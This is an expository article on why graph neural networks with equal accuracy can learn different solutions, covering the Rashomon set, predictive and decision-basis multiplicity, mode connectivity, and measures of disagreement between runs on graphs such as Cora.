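# Equally accurate graph neural networks that learn different solutions

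## Graph neural networks and the ways two accurate models can differ

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for data that form a network, such as people and their friendships, bank accounts and the payments between them, or scientific papers and their citations. Mathematicians call such a network a graph, meaning a set of nodes with edges that join some pairs of them. A GNN computes a list of numbers for each node, the node's representation, by repeatedly combining it with the representations of the neighbouring nodes. It then uses the final representation to predict something about the node, such as a paper's topic.

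Researchers usually judge these models by accuracy, the share of nodes a model classifies correctly. Zhao, Biswas and Khosla (2025) observed in *Draw a Portrait of Your Graph Data* that graph models with similar accuracy often misclassify different nodes. Two models may also agree on the class of every node but rely on different words or neighbours to predict it.

### A citation network as an example

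Much of the research on GNNs uses Cora, a network of 2,708 research papers with 5,429 citation links. Each paper is a node and each citation is an edge. Each node has a feature vector, whose 1,433 entries record which words from a fixed vocabulary occur in the paper, and a label, which is one of seven topics. The node classification task is to predict the labels of all the papers when only some are known.

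Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, used Cora to test the graph convolutional network (GCN), which remains one of the standard designs. They ignored the direction of citations, so two papers are neighbours if either cites the other.

### One layer of message passing

Most GNNs consist of a few layers that all do the same kind of work, known as message passing. *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry* (2017) set out a common form that covers at least eight earlier models:

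$$m_i = \sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}_i} M_l\big(h_i^{(l)}, h_j^{(l)}, e_{ij}\big), \qquad h_i^{(l+1)} = U_l\big(h_i^{(l)}, m_i\big)$$

Here $h_i^{(l)}$ is the representation of node $i$ after $l$ layers, and $h_i^{(0)}$ can be its feature vector. $\mathcal{N}_i$ is the set of its neighbours, and $e_{ij}$ is any data attached to the edge between $i$ and $j$ (Cora has none). The layer applies the function $M_l$ to each neighbour to produce a message, then adds the messages to get $m_i$. The sum does not depend on the order of the messages, which matters because a node's neighbours have no natural order. The function $U_l$ then combines $m_i$ with the node's old representation to produce a new one. Training adjusts the numbers inside $M_l$ and $U_l$, called weights, which all nodes share. One layer brings in information from direct neighbours, and a second brings in information from neighbours of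 neighbours.

In a GCN the messages are the neighbours' representations, scaled by a fixed factor:

$$h_i^{(l+1)} = \sigma\Big(\sum_{j} \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_i d_j}}\, h_j^{(l)} W^{(l)}\Big)$$

The sum runs over the neighbours of node $i$ and $i$ itself, and $d_i$ is the number of terms in that sum. Suppose a paper has two neighbours, so $d_i = 3$, and one neighbour also has $d_j = 3$ while the other is a well-connected paper with $d_j = 12$. The paper's own vector and the first neighbour's are each multiplied by 1/3, and the well-connected paper's vector is multiplied by 1/√36, or 1/6. The layer multiplies the sum by the weight matrix $W^{(l)}$ and applies a simple function $\sigma$, usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The last layer instead produces one score per class, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The model predicts the class with the highest probability.

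Two other designs combine the neighbours' vectors differently. *Graph Attention Networks* (Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues, 2017) introduced the graph attention network (GAT), which replaces the fixed factor with one that the network computes from the features of the two nodes, so training can give some neighbours more influence than others. *Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs* (Hamilton, Ying and Leskovec, 2017) introduced GraphSAGE, which samples a fixed number of neighbours at random, combines their vectors into one (by averaging them, for instance) and concatenates the result with the node's own vector instead of adding the two together.

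Adding a node's features to those of its neighbours mixes the two. According to Tanis, Giannella and colleagues (2024), in *Introduction to Graph Neural Networks for Machine Learning Engineers*, this tends to help when neighbours resemble each other and to hurt when they do not. Keeping the two parts side by side tends to have the opposite effect. The tendency of connected nodes to share a label is called homophily. Citation networks usually show it, because papers mostly cite work on their own topic.

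A multilayer perceptron (MLP), a simple kind of neural network, takes only the node's own feature vector as input and ignores the edges, so its accuracy shows how well papers can be classified from their words alone. In Kipf and Welling's 2016 experiments, an MLP classified 55.1% of Cora's test papers correctly and a GCN 81.5%, both averaged over 100 runs with random initial weights. Nine years later, Zhao and colleagues compared the same four designs on Cora, with the MLP as the baseline.

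### Training with the whole graph in view

The usual procedure on Cora gives the training algorithm the labels of 20 papers per topic, 140 in all. Researchers use another 500 papers to choose settings such as the size of the network, and 1,000 more for the final test. The algorithm has every paper's words and citations from the start, including those of the test papers. This is called transductive learning, which *On the Prediction Instability of Graph Neural Networks* (Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2022) defines as the case in which all nodes, features and edges are known during training, but only some of the labels are.

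The alternative is inductive learning, where the test nodes are absent during training. Tanis and colleagues illustrate the contrast with a network of co-authors. In the inductive case, the model trains on the graph for 2000 to 2004 and then classifies authors in a separate graph for 2005 to 2007. In the transductive case, it trains on the graph for the whole period, with the test authors' fields of study withheld. Hamilton and colleagues designed GraphSAGE for inductive learning, though researchers use it for both.

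During transductive training the unlabelled papers take part in the computation without being part of the target. An unlabelled paper that cites a labelled one passes its words along the edge and so affects the prediction for the labelled paper. But the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, adds up errors on the labelled papers only:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{l \in \mathcal{Y}_L} \sum_{f} Y_{lf} \ln Z_{lf}$$

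Here $\mathcal{Y}_L$ is the set of labelled nodes, $Y_{lf}$ is 1 if node $l$ belongs to class $f$ and 0 otherwise, and $Z_{lf}$ is the probability that the model assigns to that class. On Cora, the sum covers about 5% of the nodes. It does not use the classes of the remaining 2,568 papers, which include the test set.

### From Breiman's observation to the Rashomon set

In *Statistical Modeling*, the statistician Leo Breiman (2001) gave the name "Rashomon effect" to the existence of many different models with about the same minimum error. He took the name from Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses to the same incident tell very different stories about it.

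Breiman's simplest case was a linear regression. There are about 140,000 ways to pick five variables from 30, and often many of the equations come within 1% of the lowest error. Breiman printed three such equations. Only one variable appears in more than one of them, with a coefficient of −0.6 in one equation and −13.2 in another, so a reader would draw a different conclusion from each equation about which variables matter. He also reported training a small neural network 100 times on simple three-dimensional data, with new random initial weights each time, and finding 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error.

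Breiman used the effect to argue against statisticians' habit of fitting one model and reading it as an account of how nature produced the data. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) restates his argument that if many models fit equally well, the analyst cannot tell which of them generated the data.

D'Amour (2021), in *Revisiting Rashomon*, reported that the problem does not fade as neural networks become more accurate. He and 39 colleagues had trained sets of image, language and medical models whose members usually differed only in their random initial weights. Test performance was nearly identical within each set, but performance on inputs that the test did not cover, such as pixelated images, varied far more, sometimes by an order of magnitude.

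To study the effect one needs a rule for which models count as equally good. The usual rule is the Rashomon set, which Parikh (2026), in *Why are there many equally good models?*, writes as

$$\mathcal{R}(\epsilon) = \{ f \in \mathcal{F} : L(f, D) \le L^* + \epsilon \}$$

$\mathcal{F}$ is a class of models, for example all two-layer GCNs of a certain size. $L(f, D)$ is the loss of model $f$ on the data $D$, and $L^*$ is the lowest loss of any model in the class. The analyst chooses the tolerance $\epsilon$. Suppose $L$ is the error rate on Cora's 1,000 test papers, the best model classifies 820 of them correctly, and $\epsilon$ is 0.01. Then every model in the class that classifies at least 810 correctly belongs to the set.

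The definition has variants. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, measure the tolerance from a reference model fixed in advance, such as a decision rule already in use, and they distinguish the set defined by loss on the available sample from the set defined by expected loss in the whole population. For neural networks, nobody can list the full set under any of these definitions. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, therefore train a pool of models and keep those whose accuracy lies within $\epsilon$ of the best in the pool. This empirical Rashomon set contains only models that the training procedure reaches. It also depends on the best model in the pool, because one unusually accurate run raises the cutoff and can exclude other runs.

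### Three kinds of multiplicity

Writers have used "Rashomon effect" to mean several things at once. Apicella and colleagues separate these meanings, and their distinctions are worth adopting for graph neural networks.

*Solution-space multiplicity* means that many near-optimal models exist. They measure it by the number of models in the empirical Rashomon set.

*Predictive multiplicity* means that models in the set give different predictions for the same input. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun, 2019) introduced the term and its usual measure, ambiguity, which is the share of inputs on which at least two of the models conflict. Marx and colleagues found an ambiguity of 44% on one re-arrest data set. One model that differs from the rest is enough to make an input count, so adding models to the set never lowers ambiguity, and a high value does not show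 that the typical pair of models disagrees often.

*Decision-basis multiplicity* means that models give the same prediction for the same input but associate it with different evidence. To estimate it, Apicella and colleagues take pairs of models that agree on an input's class and apply a post-hoc explainer, which scores how much each feature contributed to a trained model's prediction. They then compute the fraction of the $k$ highest-scoring features that the two models have in common. For a GNN, the evidence includes nodes and edges as well as features.

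### Why one kind does not imply the next

Different weights need not mean a different model in any useful sense. Kipf and Welling's two-layer GCN computes

$$Z = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\hat{A}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\hat{A} X W^{(0)})\, W^{(1)}\big)$$

where $X$ holds the features of all nodes and $\hat{A}$ the edges with their fixed factors. On Cora the middle layer has 16 hidden units, each of which corresponds to one column of $W^{(0)}$ and one row of $W^{(1)}$. Now shuffle the columns of $W^{(0)}$ and put the rows of $W^{(1)}$ in the same new order. In symbols, a permutation matrix $P$ turns the weights into $W^{(0)}P$ and $P^\top W^{(1)}$. ReLU acts on each entry separately, so it makes no difference whether the shuffle comes before or after it, and $P P^\top$ cancels out. Every probability for every node stays exactly as it was, on this graph and on any altered version of it. The evidence behind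 each prediction is unchanged too. Sixteen units can stand in 16! orders, so a single trained GCN has about 21 trillion twins that differ from it in their weights and in nothing else.

If two models of the same design assign different classes to the same node, their weights must differ, unless the computation involves randomness, as it does when GraphSAGE draws a new sample of neighbours.

Many near-optimal models can exist without disagreeing much. Apicella and colleagues trained pools of 100 networks and varied one source of randomness at a time: the initial weights, the order of the training examples, or dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. On tabular data, varying the initial weights tended to produce the smallest Rashomon sets and the highest ambiguity. Varying example order or dropout produced larger sets whose members agreed more. Among models of similar accuracy,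 ambiguity reached about 50% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, but mostly stayed below 20% on pictures of clothing.

These figures do not apply to graphs, because the experiments used none. The standard GCN procedure also lacks one of the three sources, the order of examples, because it processes the whole graph in every training step. But equally accurate GNNs can still differ. Two runs with 80% accuracy on 1,000 test papers may misclassify the same 200 papers, or they may misclassify 200 each with no overlap and so disagree on 400. Real GNNs fall between these extremes. Klabunde and Lemmerich found in 2022 that up to a third of the misclassified nodes differ between runs.

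*Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) shows that models with identical yes-or-no predictions can assign conflicting probabilities to the same case. If one GNN assigns a paper to a class with a probability of 0.51 and another assigns it to the same class with a probability of 0.99, comparing only the predicted classes shows no disagreement.

Two models can also agree in their predictions while relying on different inputs. Parikh gives the textbook case of two variables with a correlation of about 0.99, where a model that relies on the first and a model that relies on the second make nearly the same errors. The same could happen in a citation network where one word appears in every paper on a topic and in no others, and papers cite only within their own topic. GraphSAGE has separate weights for a paper's own vector and its neighbours' vector, so one model could set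 all the neighbour weights to zero and use the word in the paper itself, while another could set the weights for the paper's own words to zero and use the word in the neighbouring papers. Both would classify every connected paper correctly. If a paper's citations were deleted, the first model's answer would stay the same, but the second would have no information with which to classify the paper.

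The evidence is harder to read from the weights of real networks. In experiments by Apicella and colleagues, models with different initial weights generally shared fewer top-scoring features than models that differed only in example order or dropout, even where they predicted the same class. The gap was clear on tabular data and weak on images. Apicella and colleagues treat low overlap as evidence of a different decision basis, but not as proof, because different explainers can disagree even about a single model.

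## Why one graph supports several equally accurate solutions

In a citation network, a paper's topic is usually evident both from its own words and from those of neighboring papers. When homophily is strong, these two sources overlap so much that a model can rely on either one or a mix of both and score about the same.

Subedi, Kerstetter and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding When Graph Convolutional Networks Help*, measured this overlap on Amazon Computers, a network of 13,752 products in ten categories. An edge joins two products that customers often buy together, and 77.7% of the edges join products of the same category. Each product's features record the words in its reviews. The models were scored by macro-F1. For each category, F1 combines the share of its products that a model finds with the share of the model's guesses for that category that are right, and macro-F1 averages these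 scores with equal weight for every category. A logistic regression, a simple classifier that used only the words, scored 0.833, and a GCN, which also used the edges, scored 0.853. When the researchers replaced every product's features with random numbers, the logistic regression's score fell to 0.079, while the GCN scored 0.859.

Words alone are enough for a score of about 0.83 on this graph, and edges alone are enough for about 0.86. The random numbers contain no information about categories, but they distinguish one product from another. Two products with many neighbours in common get similar sums, so a GCN can learn from a labelled product what to predict for an unlabelled one. The experiment does not show which evidence the ordinary GCN used, since a network trained on the real words could have reached 0.853 using either.

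The models also differed by category, despite their similar overall scores. When Subedi and colleagues kept only a tenth of the training labels, the GCN scored 22.8 points higher than the logistic regression in one category and about three points lower in two others.

### Ten papers and two rules

Suppose a test set has ten papers, each on one of two topics. One rule classifies a paper by its own words, and another gives it the topic of most of its neighbours.

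| Test papers | Own-words rule | Neighbour-majority rule | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | right | right | same prediction, different evidence |
| 7 and 8 | right | wrong | different predictions |
| 9 and 10 | wrong | right | different predictions |

Papers 7 and 8 might apply methods from one field to problems in the other, so most of their citations lead to the wrong topic. Papers 9 and 10 might have vague abstracts but cite their own field.

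Both rules score 80% but make errors on different papers, so they disagree on four of the ten, which is predictive multiplicity. They agree on papers 1 to 6 but for different reasons, which is decision-basis multiplicity. Neither is visible from accuracy alone. For every paper, at least one rule gives the correct label, but a model could score 100% only if the data indicated which rule to use for each paper.

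Real graphs behave somewhat like this. *Demystifying Structural Disparity in Graph Neural Networks* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared a GCN with an MLP trained to imitate a GNN's predictions. The MLP predicted from a node's own features alone, yet it was about as accurate overall as GNNs. On two homophilic citation networks, PubMed and ogbn-arxiv, the MLP was more accurate than the GCN on nodes that shared a class with at most 40% of their neighbours, while the GCN was more accurate on nodes whose neighbours mostly shared their class.

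*Disentangling Homophily and Rarity* (Ness, Ikhwantri and Marijan, 2026) tested an ordinary MLP and six GNNs on the same two graphs, PubMed and ogbn-arxiv. Nodes that share a class with fewer than a quarter of their neighbours make up about 14% of PubMed and 18% of ogbn-arxiv. On these nodes, the GCN's accuracy was 37 points below its overall accuracy on PubMed and 52 points below on ogbn-arxiv. The MLP's accuracy dropped less, by 21 and 27 points, and it had the best macro-F1 of all seven models on these nodes.

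An MLP ignores edges, so its own drop must mean that nodes with unusual neighbours also tend to have features that are harder to classify. Features and neighbours are therefore both misleading for the same node more often than in the ten-paper example, where this never happens. Equally accurate models on such a graph should disagree less than the example suggests, but Ness and colleagues did not select their models for equal accuracy, so their figures cannot show how much less.

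They also found that one set of node representations can support several classifiers. They took trained GNNs, froze everything except the last layer, and retrained that layer with a loss that gives more weight to the group of nodes the model currently classifies worst. For GraphSAGE on PubMed, this raised macro-F1 on the nodes with few same-class neighbours by 0.116, compared with 0.162 when they retrained the whole network in the same way. So most of the information needed to classify these nodes was already in the representations, but the original last layer had not used it. Performance on the other nodes often fell as a result of the retraining.

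### What the labels leave open

The standard GCN on Cora has 23,040 weights and is trained on 140 labels, so many settings of the weights fit every label. Whether the labels fit a rule based on a paper's words better than one based on its neighbours depends on which papers are labelled. If every labelled paper resembles papers 1 to 6, both rules fit perfectly and the loss does not distinguish between them. A labelled paper like number 7 counts against the neighbour rule, and one like number 9 counts against the words rule.

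If one rule is really more accurate, more labels can show which, but it may take thousands. Suppose the words rule is right on about 81% of all papers and the neighbour rule on about 79%, including 21% where only the words rule is right and 19% where only the neighbour rule is. In a random sample of $n$ labelled papers, the measured gap between the two accuracies has a standard error of about $\sqrt{0.4/n}$. For the true gap of 0.02 to be twice the standard error, $n$ must be about 4,000, which is more than the 2,708 papers in Cora.

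More labels also help if a third rule is more accurate than both, such as one that relies on words unless the abstract is very short. Labelled papers like numbers 7 to 10 would reveal such a rule. But if the two rules are equally accurate and nothing in the data shows which to trust, we cannot choose between them using labels from the same graph, however many we have.

On Amazon Computers, extra labels made the choice between the GCN and logistic regression, which doesn't use edges, less clear by narrowing the GCN's lead. With a tenth of the training labels, the GCN scored 0.835 and the logistic regression 0.775. With half of them, the scores were 0.851 and 0.830, and with all of them, 0.853 and 0.833.

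Changing the graph is often a better test than adding more labels. If papers began to cite mainly outside their own topic, the neighbour rule would fail but the words rule would still work. Ness and colleagues ran a test of this kind on trained GCNs and GraphSAGE models. They rewired edges at random, keeping each node's number of neighbours the same, and did not retrain the models. Rewiring that gave nodes more neighbours of their own class always improved performance. These models clearly used the neighbours, since rewiring would not have changed the predictions of a model that relied only on a node's own features.

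### When the labels do not depend on the graph

Bechler-Speicher, Amos and colleagues (2023) found, in *Graph Neural Networks Use Graphs When They Shouldn't*, that GNNs often fail to learn to ignore useless edges. Most of their tasks involved classifying whole graphs instead of single nodes. In one task, the class depended only on the sum of the nodes' features, and the edges were random. The GNN had separate weights for a node's own features and for its neighbours' features, so it could have ignored the edges by setting the neighbour weights to zero. It reached 94.5% accuracy when trained with the edges and 97.5% when trained without them. It also did better without edges on two real molecular datasets, and the researchers report similar trends for node classification.

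Their theory shows why training can fail to find the simpler solution. Take a GNN with one layer and no activation function, which adds up its node outputs to get a score for the whole graph. Its score is

$$s = w_1 \cdot \sum_i x_i + w_2 \cdot \sum_i d_i x_i$$

where $x_i$ is the feature vector of node $i$, $d_i$ is its number of neighbours, $w_1$ holds the weights for own features, and $w_2$ holds the weights for neighbours' features. If every node has the same number of neighbours $r$, the graph is regular and the score becomes

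$$s = (w_1 + r\,w_2) \cdot \sum_i x_i$$

Only the combination $w_1 + r w_2$ affects the score. Suppose $r = 3$ and the correct combination is some vector $v$. The pair $w_1 = v$, $w_2 = 0$ ignores the edges, while the pair $w_1 = 0$, $w_2 = v/3$ uses a node's features only through its neighbours. Both give the same score to every graph in which each node has three neighbours, so no number of such graphs would distinguish them.

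Gradient descent, the usual training method, converges to a different solution from these two: the pair with the smallest weights overall among those that separate the classes equally well. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues prove that this pair satisfies $w_2 = r w_1$. With $r = 3$, $w_1 = v/10$ and $w_2 = 3v/10$, so the neighbour weights are three times as large as the own-feature weights, although the labels do not depend on the edges.

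This solution can misclassify a different graph. It gives a node with $d$ neighbours a weight of $(1 + 3d)/10$, so an isolated node has weight 0.1 and a node with three neighbours has weight 1. Suppose each node has a single feature, $v = 1$, and the graph consists of five isolated nodes with the value +1 and four nodes, all joined to each other, with the value −1. The true sum is +1, so the graph is in the positive class, but the trained model computes 0.5 − 4 = −3.5 and classifies it as negative.

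Bechler-Speicher and colleagues prove a general version of this result. For some pairs of graph distributions, a linear GNN trained on unlimited data from one has an error rate of at least 25% on the other, even though the same rule labels both and ignores edges. Regular graphs are an exception. A model trained on graphs with three neighbours per node makes no errors on graphs with five, because every node's weight changes by the same factor. Models trained on regular graphs also did best in the paper's experiments.

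The design of the network also limits which solutions training can reach. A GCN applies the same weights to a node and its neighbours, so unlike GraphSAGE, it cannot ignore the neighbours. *On Local Aggregation in Heterophilic Graphs* (2021) reports that on synthetic graphs, GCNs lost much of their accuracy when about half of a node's neighbours shared its class, while GraphSAGE behaved almost like an MLP and lost only a little. The more recent results on Amazon Computers are consistent with this. The GCN did worse than the logistic regression mainly in categories where words already predicted the category well and many neighbours belonged to other categories, though only two of the ten categories were like this.

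### What changes from one run to the next

If the data allow several solutions, the details of training determine which one a run reaches. Four sources of variation are easy to confuse.

*Random initialisation* gives the network random weights before training. Gradient descent then adjusts them step by step to reduce the loss. The loss of a neural network has many low points, so different starting weights can lead to different low points.

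*Dropout* switches off different units in each run, so even two runs with the same initial weights take different steps from the start. Neighbour sampling in GraphSAGE has a similar effect.

*Data splits* decide which nodes have labels during training, so they change the loss. Two models trained on different splits have solved different problems, and one may have seen the labels of nodes on which the other is tested. A comparison meant to isolate the randomness of training should keep the split fixed, but many experiments vary both the split and the random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices). Ness and colleagues trained each model 30 times per graph, using ten splits with three seeds each on PubMed and one split with 30 seeds on ogbn-arxiv. The spread between runs therefore reflects both splits and seeds on PubMed, but only seeds on ogbn-arxiv. According to Parikh's review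 of earlier work, splits often cause more variation than seeds do.

*Hardware nondeterminism* comes from rounding. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A graphics processor (GPU) may add a node's incoming messages in a different order each time, and training can amplify the resulting differences, even with a fixed seed. *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024) reports 1,000 non-reproducible GraphSAGE models on Cora from this source alone.

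Parikh's January 2026 review places such effects within a wider account of why many good models exist, dividing the causes into statistical, structural and procedural ones.

The statistical causes are limited samples and noise. Their effect shrinks with more data, but on a fixed graph the number of labeled examples can't exceed the number of nodes.

Structural causes remain even with unlimited data of the same kind. One is a loss with several low points, and another is missing information. If Cora's word lists and citations do not show which papers cross between fields, a model may be unable to tell papers like number 7 from papers like number 9. Resolving the ambiguity would then require a new kind of data, such as the full text, or an added assumption.

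Procedural causes are choices made in training, including the starting weights, when training stops, and the class of models considered. Parikh notes that restricting the class can shrink or enlarge the set of good models. Choosing a GCN, for instance, rules out the solution that uses only a paper's own words. But if the best rule lies outside the class, many approximations to it may do about equally well.

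These groups overlap in practice. Initial weights count as a procedural cause, for example, but they would matter far less if the loss had only one minimum. Parikh therefore warns that it is hard to attribute the multiplicity in a given case to one cause.

### Paths between two trained models

Researchers can study how separate runs relate by examining the loss between them. Let $\theta_a$ and $\theta_b$ be the weights of two trained models of the same design. The simplest path from one to the other is a straight line:

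$$\phi(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_a + \alpha\,\theta_b, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

At $\alpha = 0.5$, each weight is the average of the two models' weights. Every point on the path is a complete network, so one can measure its loss without any further training. The loss barrier is the largest amount by which the loss along the path exceeds a steady change from one end to the other:

$$B(\theta_a, \theta_b) = \max_{\alpha}\Big[L(\phi(\alpha)) - \big((1-\alpha)L(\theta_a) + \alpha L(\theta_b)\big)\Big]$$

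If both models have a loss of 0.5 and the loss peaks at 1.3 halfway between them, the barrier is 0.8. Two models show mode connectivity if some simple path between them has a barrier close to zero, and linear mode connectivity if the straight line does. ("Mode" here means a set of weights at which the loss is low.)

Where the straight line fails, a curve may succeed. A common choice is the quadratic Bézier curve:

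$$\phi(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,p(\alpha) + \alpha\,q(\alpha)$$

Here $p(\alpha)$ lies a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along the straight line from $\theta_a$ to a third set of weights, $\theta_c$, and $q(\alpha)$ lies the same fraction of the way from $\theta_c$ to $\theta_b$. The curve joins the two trained models and bends towards $\theta_c$, which the researcher trains to keep the loss along the curve low.

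Two networks can compute the same function and still have a high barrier on the straight line between their weights, because their hidden units are in a different order. For example, suppose a network has one input $x$ and two hidden units. The first unit computes ReLU($x$), the second computes ReLU($-x$), and the output is the first minus the second, which equals $x$. Swapping the two units together with their output weights gives a second network whose output is also $x$. At the midpoint of the line between the two networks, where their weights are averaged, each unit's input weight is the average of 1 and −1, which is 0, so the averaged network outputs 0 for every input.

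*Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) reviews earlier research on this in other kinds of network. Work from 2020 found linear connectivity between networks that started from the same partly trained weights. Later studies found it between separately trained networks after reordering their hidden units to match. A 2022 conjecture is that most pairs of trained networks are linearly connected after a suitable reordering.

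For GNNs, matching the hidden units may not be enough. In *Training-Free Cross-Architecture Merging for Graph Neural Networks*, Bhattacharya, Kalsariya and Manwani (2026) merged pairs of GNNs trained on different labels for the same graph. Even after they aligned the two networks' representations, the merged network's messages had a different distribution from those in the original networks, so they added a separate step to correct the difference.

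### Loss barriers in graph neural networks

In *Unveiling Mode Connectivity in Graph Neural Networks*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) present what they describe as the first study of mode connectivity in GNNs. They used 12 graphs, including citation, co-purchase and co-authorship networks and links between Wikipedia pages. Their main model was a GCN for node classification. They varied only one aspect of training at a time, such as the initialisation or the order of the data. They then measured loss and accuracy on training and test nodes along straight lines and Bézier curves between the trained models. They ran each experiment three times with different seeds and report the averages.

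The results depended strongly on the graph. On the citation networks Cora and Citeseer, the loss rose only slightly along the straight line between solutions. On Coauthor-CS, a network of computer scientists who have written papers together, and Squirrel, a set of Wikipedia pages, the loss rose steeply and accuracy fell sharply. A Bézier curve avoided most of these rises in loss, so the solutions were usually connected by a low-loss path even when that path was not straight.

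GraphSAGE and GAT had barriers similar to the GCN's, but those of an MLP, which does no message passing, were clearly different. Li and colleagues concluded that the graph matters more than how a GNN combines neighbours.

Experiments on artificial graphs with two classes show which graph properties affect the barriers between solutions. Each node's features scatter around the average for its class, with spread $\sigma$. Two nodes of the same class are joined with probability $p_{\text{in}}$, and two nodes of different classes with probability $p_{\text{out}}$. Homophily is then $h = p_{\text{in}}/(p_{\text{in}}+p_{\text{out}})$. Barriers were lower on denser graphs and on graphs whose classes had more distinct features. They were highest at intermediate homophily and lower when homophily was high or low.

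Li and colleagues derived an upper bound on the barrier that has the same pattern:

$$B \le O\left(\sigma\sqrt{D \log n}\left[C_2\sqrt{\frac{\log n}{d_{\min}}} - \frac{(h-\tfrac12)^2}{C_1}\,(p_{\text{in}}+p_{\text{out}})\right]\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of nodes, $D$ the number of features, $d_{\min}$ the smallest number of neighbours, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants. The term $(h-\tfrac12)^2$ is zero at $h = 0.5$ and grows on either side, reaching 0.16 at $h = 0.1$ and $h = 0.9$, so the bound is loosest in the middle. This makes sense for two classes, because at $h = 0.5$ a node's neighbours are evenly divided between the classes and don't help predict its own. At $h = 0.1$ most neighbours belong to the opposite class, which makes them useful for prediction again. An upper bound only limits how high a barrier can be, so the evidence that barriers are actually higher in the middle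 comes from the experiments.

Homophily does not explain all the differences between real graphs. Li and colleagues suggest that co-authorship networks have higher barriers than citation networks because researchers often belong to several communities at once, which blurs the boundaries between classes. They did not test this explanation separately. Their formula for the straight line also averages the weights without reordering hidden units, so some of the measured barriers may come from the order of the units rather than from differences in what the models compute.

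### What a low-loss path does not show

A low-loss path can connect two models that have learned different things. Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) showed this for image classifiers in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*. They added a small box to photographs, placing it according to what each photograph showed, and trained one network on pictures with the boxes and another on pictures without them. When they moved the boxes to random positions, the first network's accuracy dropped sharply and the second's did not change. So the two networks relied on different evidence, yet a quadratic curve of low loss connected them.

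Lubana and colleagues found no straight line of low loss connecting the two models, even after reordering the hidden units. They argue that if a loss barrier remains on the straight line after accounting for such symmetries, the models must use different mechanisms. But two models can also use different mechanisms without a barrier between them, and a graph provides a simple example.

Suppose one word identifies a topic, and each paper's value $x$ for this word equals the average of its neighbours' values. A model computes the score $a \cdot x_{\text{own}} + b \cdot x_{\text{neighbours}}$, which on this graph equals $(a+b)x$. One trained model has $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, so it uses only the paper's own value. Another has $a = 0$ and $b = 1$, so it uses only the neighbours' average. Every model on the straight line between them has $a + b = 1$ and gives the same scores, so the barrier is zero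 even though the two models use different inputs.

The low-loss curves that Li and colleagues found between GNNs do not show whether the models at the two ends of a curve use the same words and neighbours. Lubana and colleagues compare models by changing the input, and count two as mechanistically similar if the same kinds of change leave the loss of both unaffected. On a citation network, one could shuffle words between papers in one test, remove citations in another, and check whether both models lose accuracy in the same tests.

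## Measuring how often retrained models disagree

Researchers measure how often retraining changes a model's predictions by training the same model several times and counting the nodes whose predicted class differs between runs.

The basic measure is disagreement, which some papers call churn or jitter. For two runs $f_1$ and $f_2$ of the same setup it is

$$d = \mathbb{E}_{x,f_1,f_2}\big[\mathbb{1}\{\hat{y}_1(x) \neq \hat{y}_2(x)\}\big]$$

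where $\hat{y}_1(x)$ and $\hat{y}_2(x)$ are the classes that the two runs assign to node $x$. The bracket is 1 if the classes differ and 0 if they match, and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over test nodes and over pairs of runs. Fifty runs make 1,225 pairs.

$d$ averages over pairs of runs, so it describes what to expect from a typical retraining. Ambiguity can be much higher. If 49 of 50 runs give a node the same class and one run gives it a different class, the node counts fully towards ambiguity, but only 49 of the 1,225 pairs, or 4%, disagree on it.

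One can also compute disagreement for a single node. If a share $p_c$ of many runs assigns the node to class $c$, two runs picked at random disagree on it with probability $1 - \sum_c p_c^2$. An even split between two classes gives 0.5, and a split of 90% to 10% gives 0.18. The overall $d$ is the average of these values across nodes, so the same $d$ can reflect strong disagreement on a few nodes or mild disagreement on many. With $d = 0.1$, a fifth of the nodes might be evenly split, or more than half might be split 90% to 10%, with the remaining nodes never changing in either case.

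### The limits that accuracy sets

Suppose the two models have error rates $e_1$ and $e_2$. They can disagree on a node only if at least one of them is wrong, so the disagreement cannot exceed the sum of the error rates. And they must disagree wherever exactly one of them is wrong, so it cannot be smaller than the difference:

$$|e_1 - e_2| \le d_{12} \le \min(1,\ e_1 + e_2)$$

*Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) gives an example of two models with accuracies of 90% and 91%. If the better model fixes some of the other's errors and adds none of its own, they disagree on 1% of cases. If they have no errors in common, they disagree on 19%.

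The lowest possible disagreement between equally accurate models is zero, whatever their accuracy. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) points out that a fully deterministic training procedure produces models that never disagree, even if they are poor.

The upper limit makes raw disagreement awkward to compare across datasets. Two models with 95% accuracy can disagree on at most 10% of nodes, and two models with 70% accuracy on up to 60%. Klabunde and Lemmerich therefore also use a normalised version, which places the disagreement of each pair on a scale from its lower limit to its upper limit and then averages over pairs:

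$$d_{\text{norm}} = \mathbb{E}_{f_1,f_2}\left[\frac{d_{12} - \min d_{12}}{\max d_{12} - \min d_{12}}\right]$$

The result is 0 if the models disagree as little as their accuracies allow, and 1 if they disagree as much as possible.

### Disagreement after a right or a wrong answer

Two further measures separate the nodes that the first model classifies correctly from those it gets wrong. True disagreement, $d_{\text{True}}$, is the probability that the second model predicts a different class given that the first is right. False disagreement, $d_{\text{False}}$, is the same probability given that the first is wrong. (The names refer to the first prediction. Neither kind of disagreement is more real than the other.)

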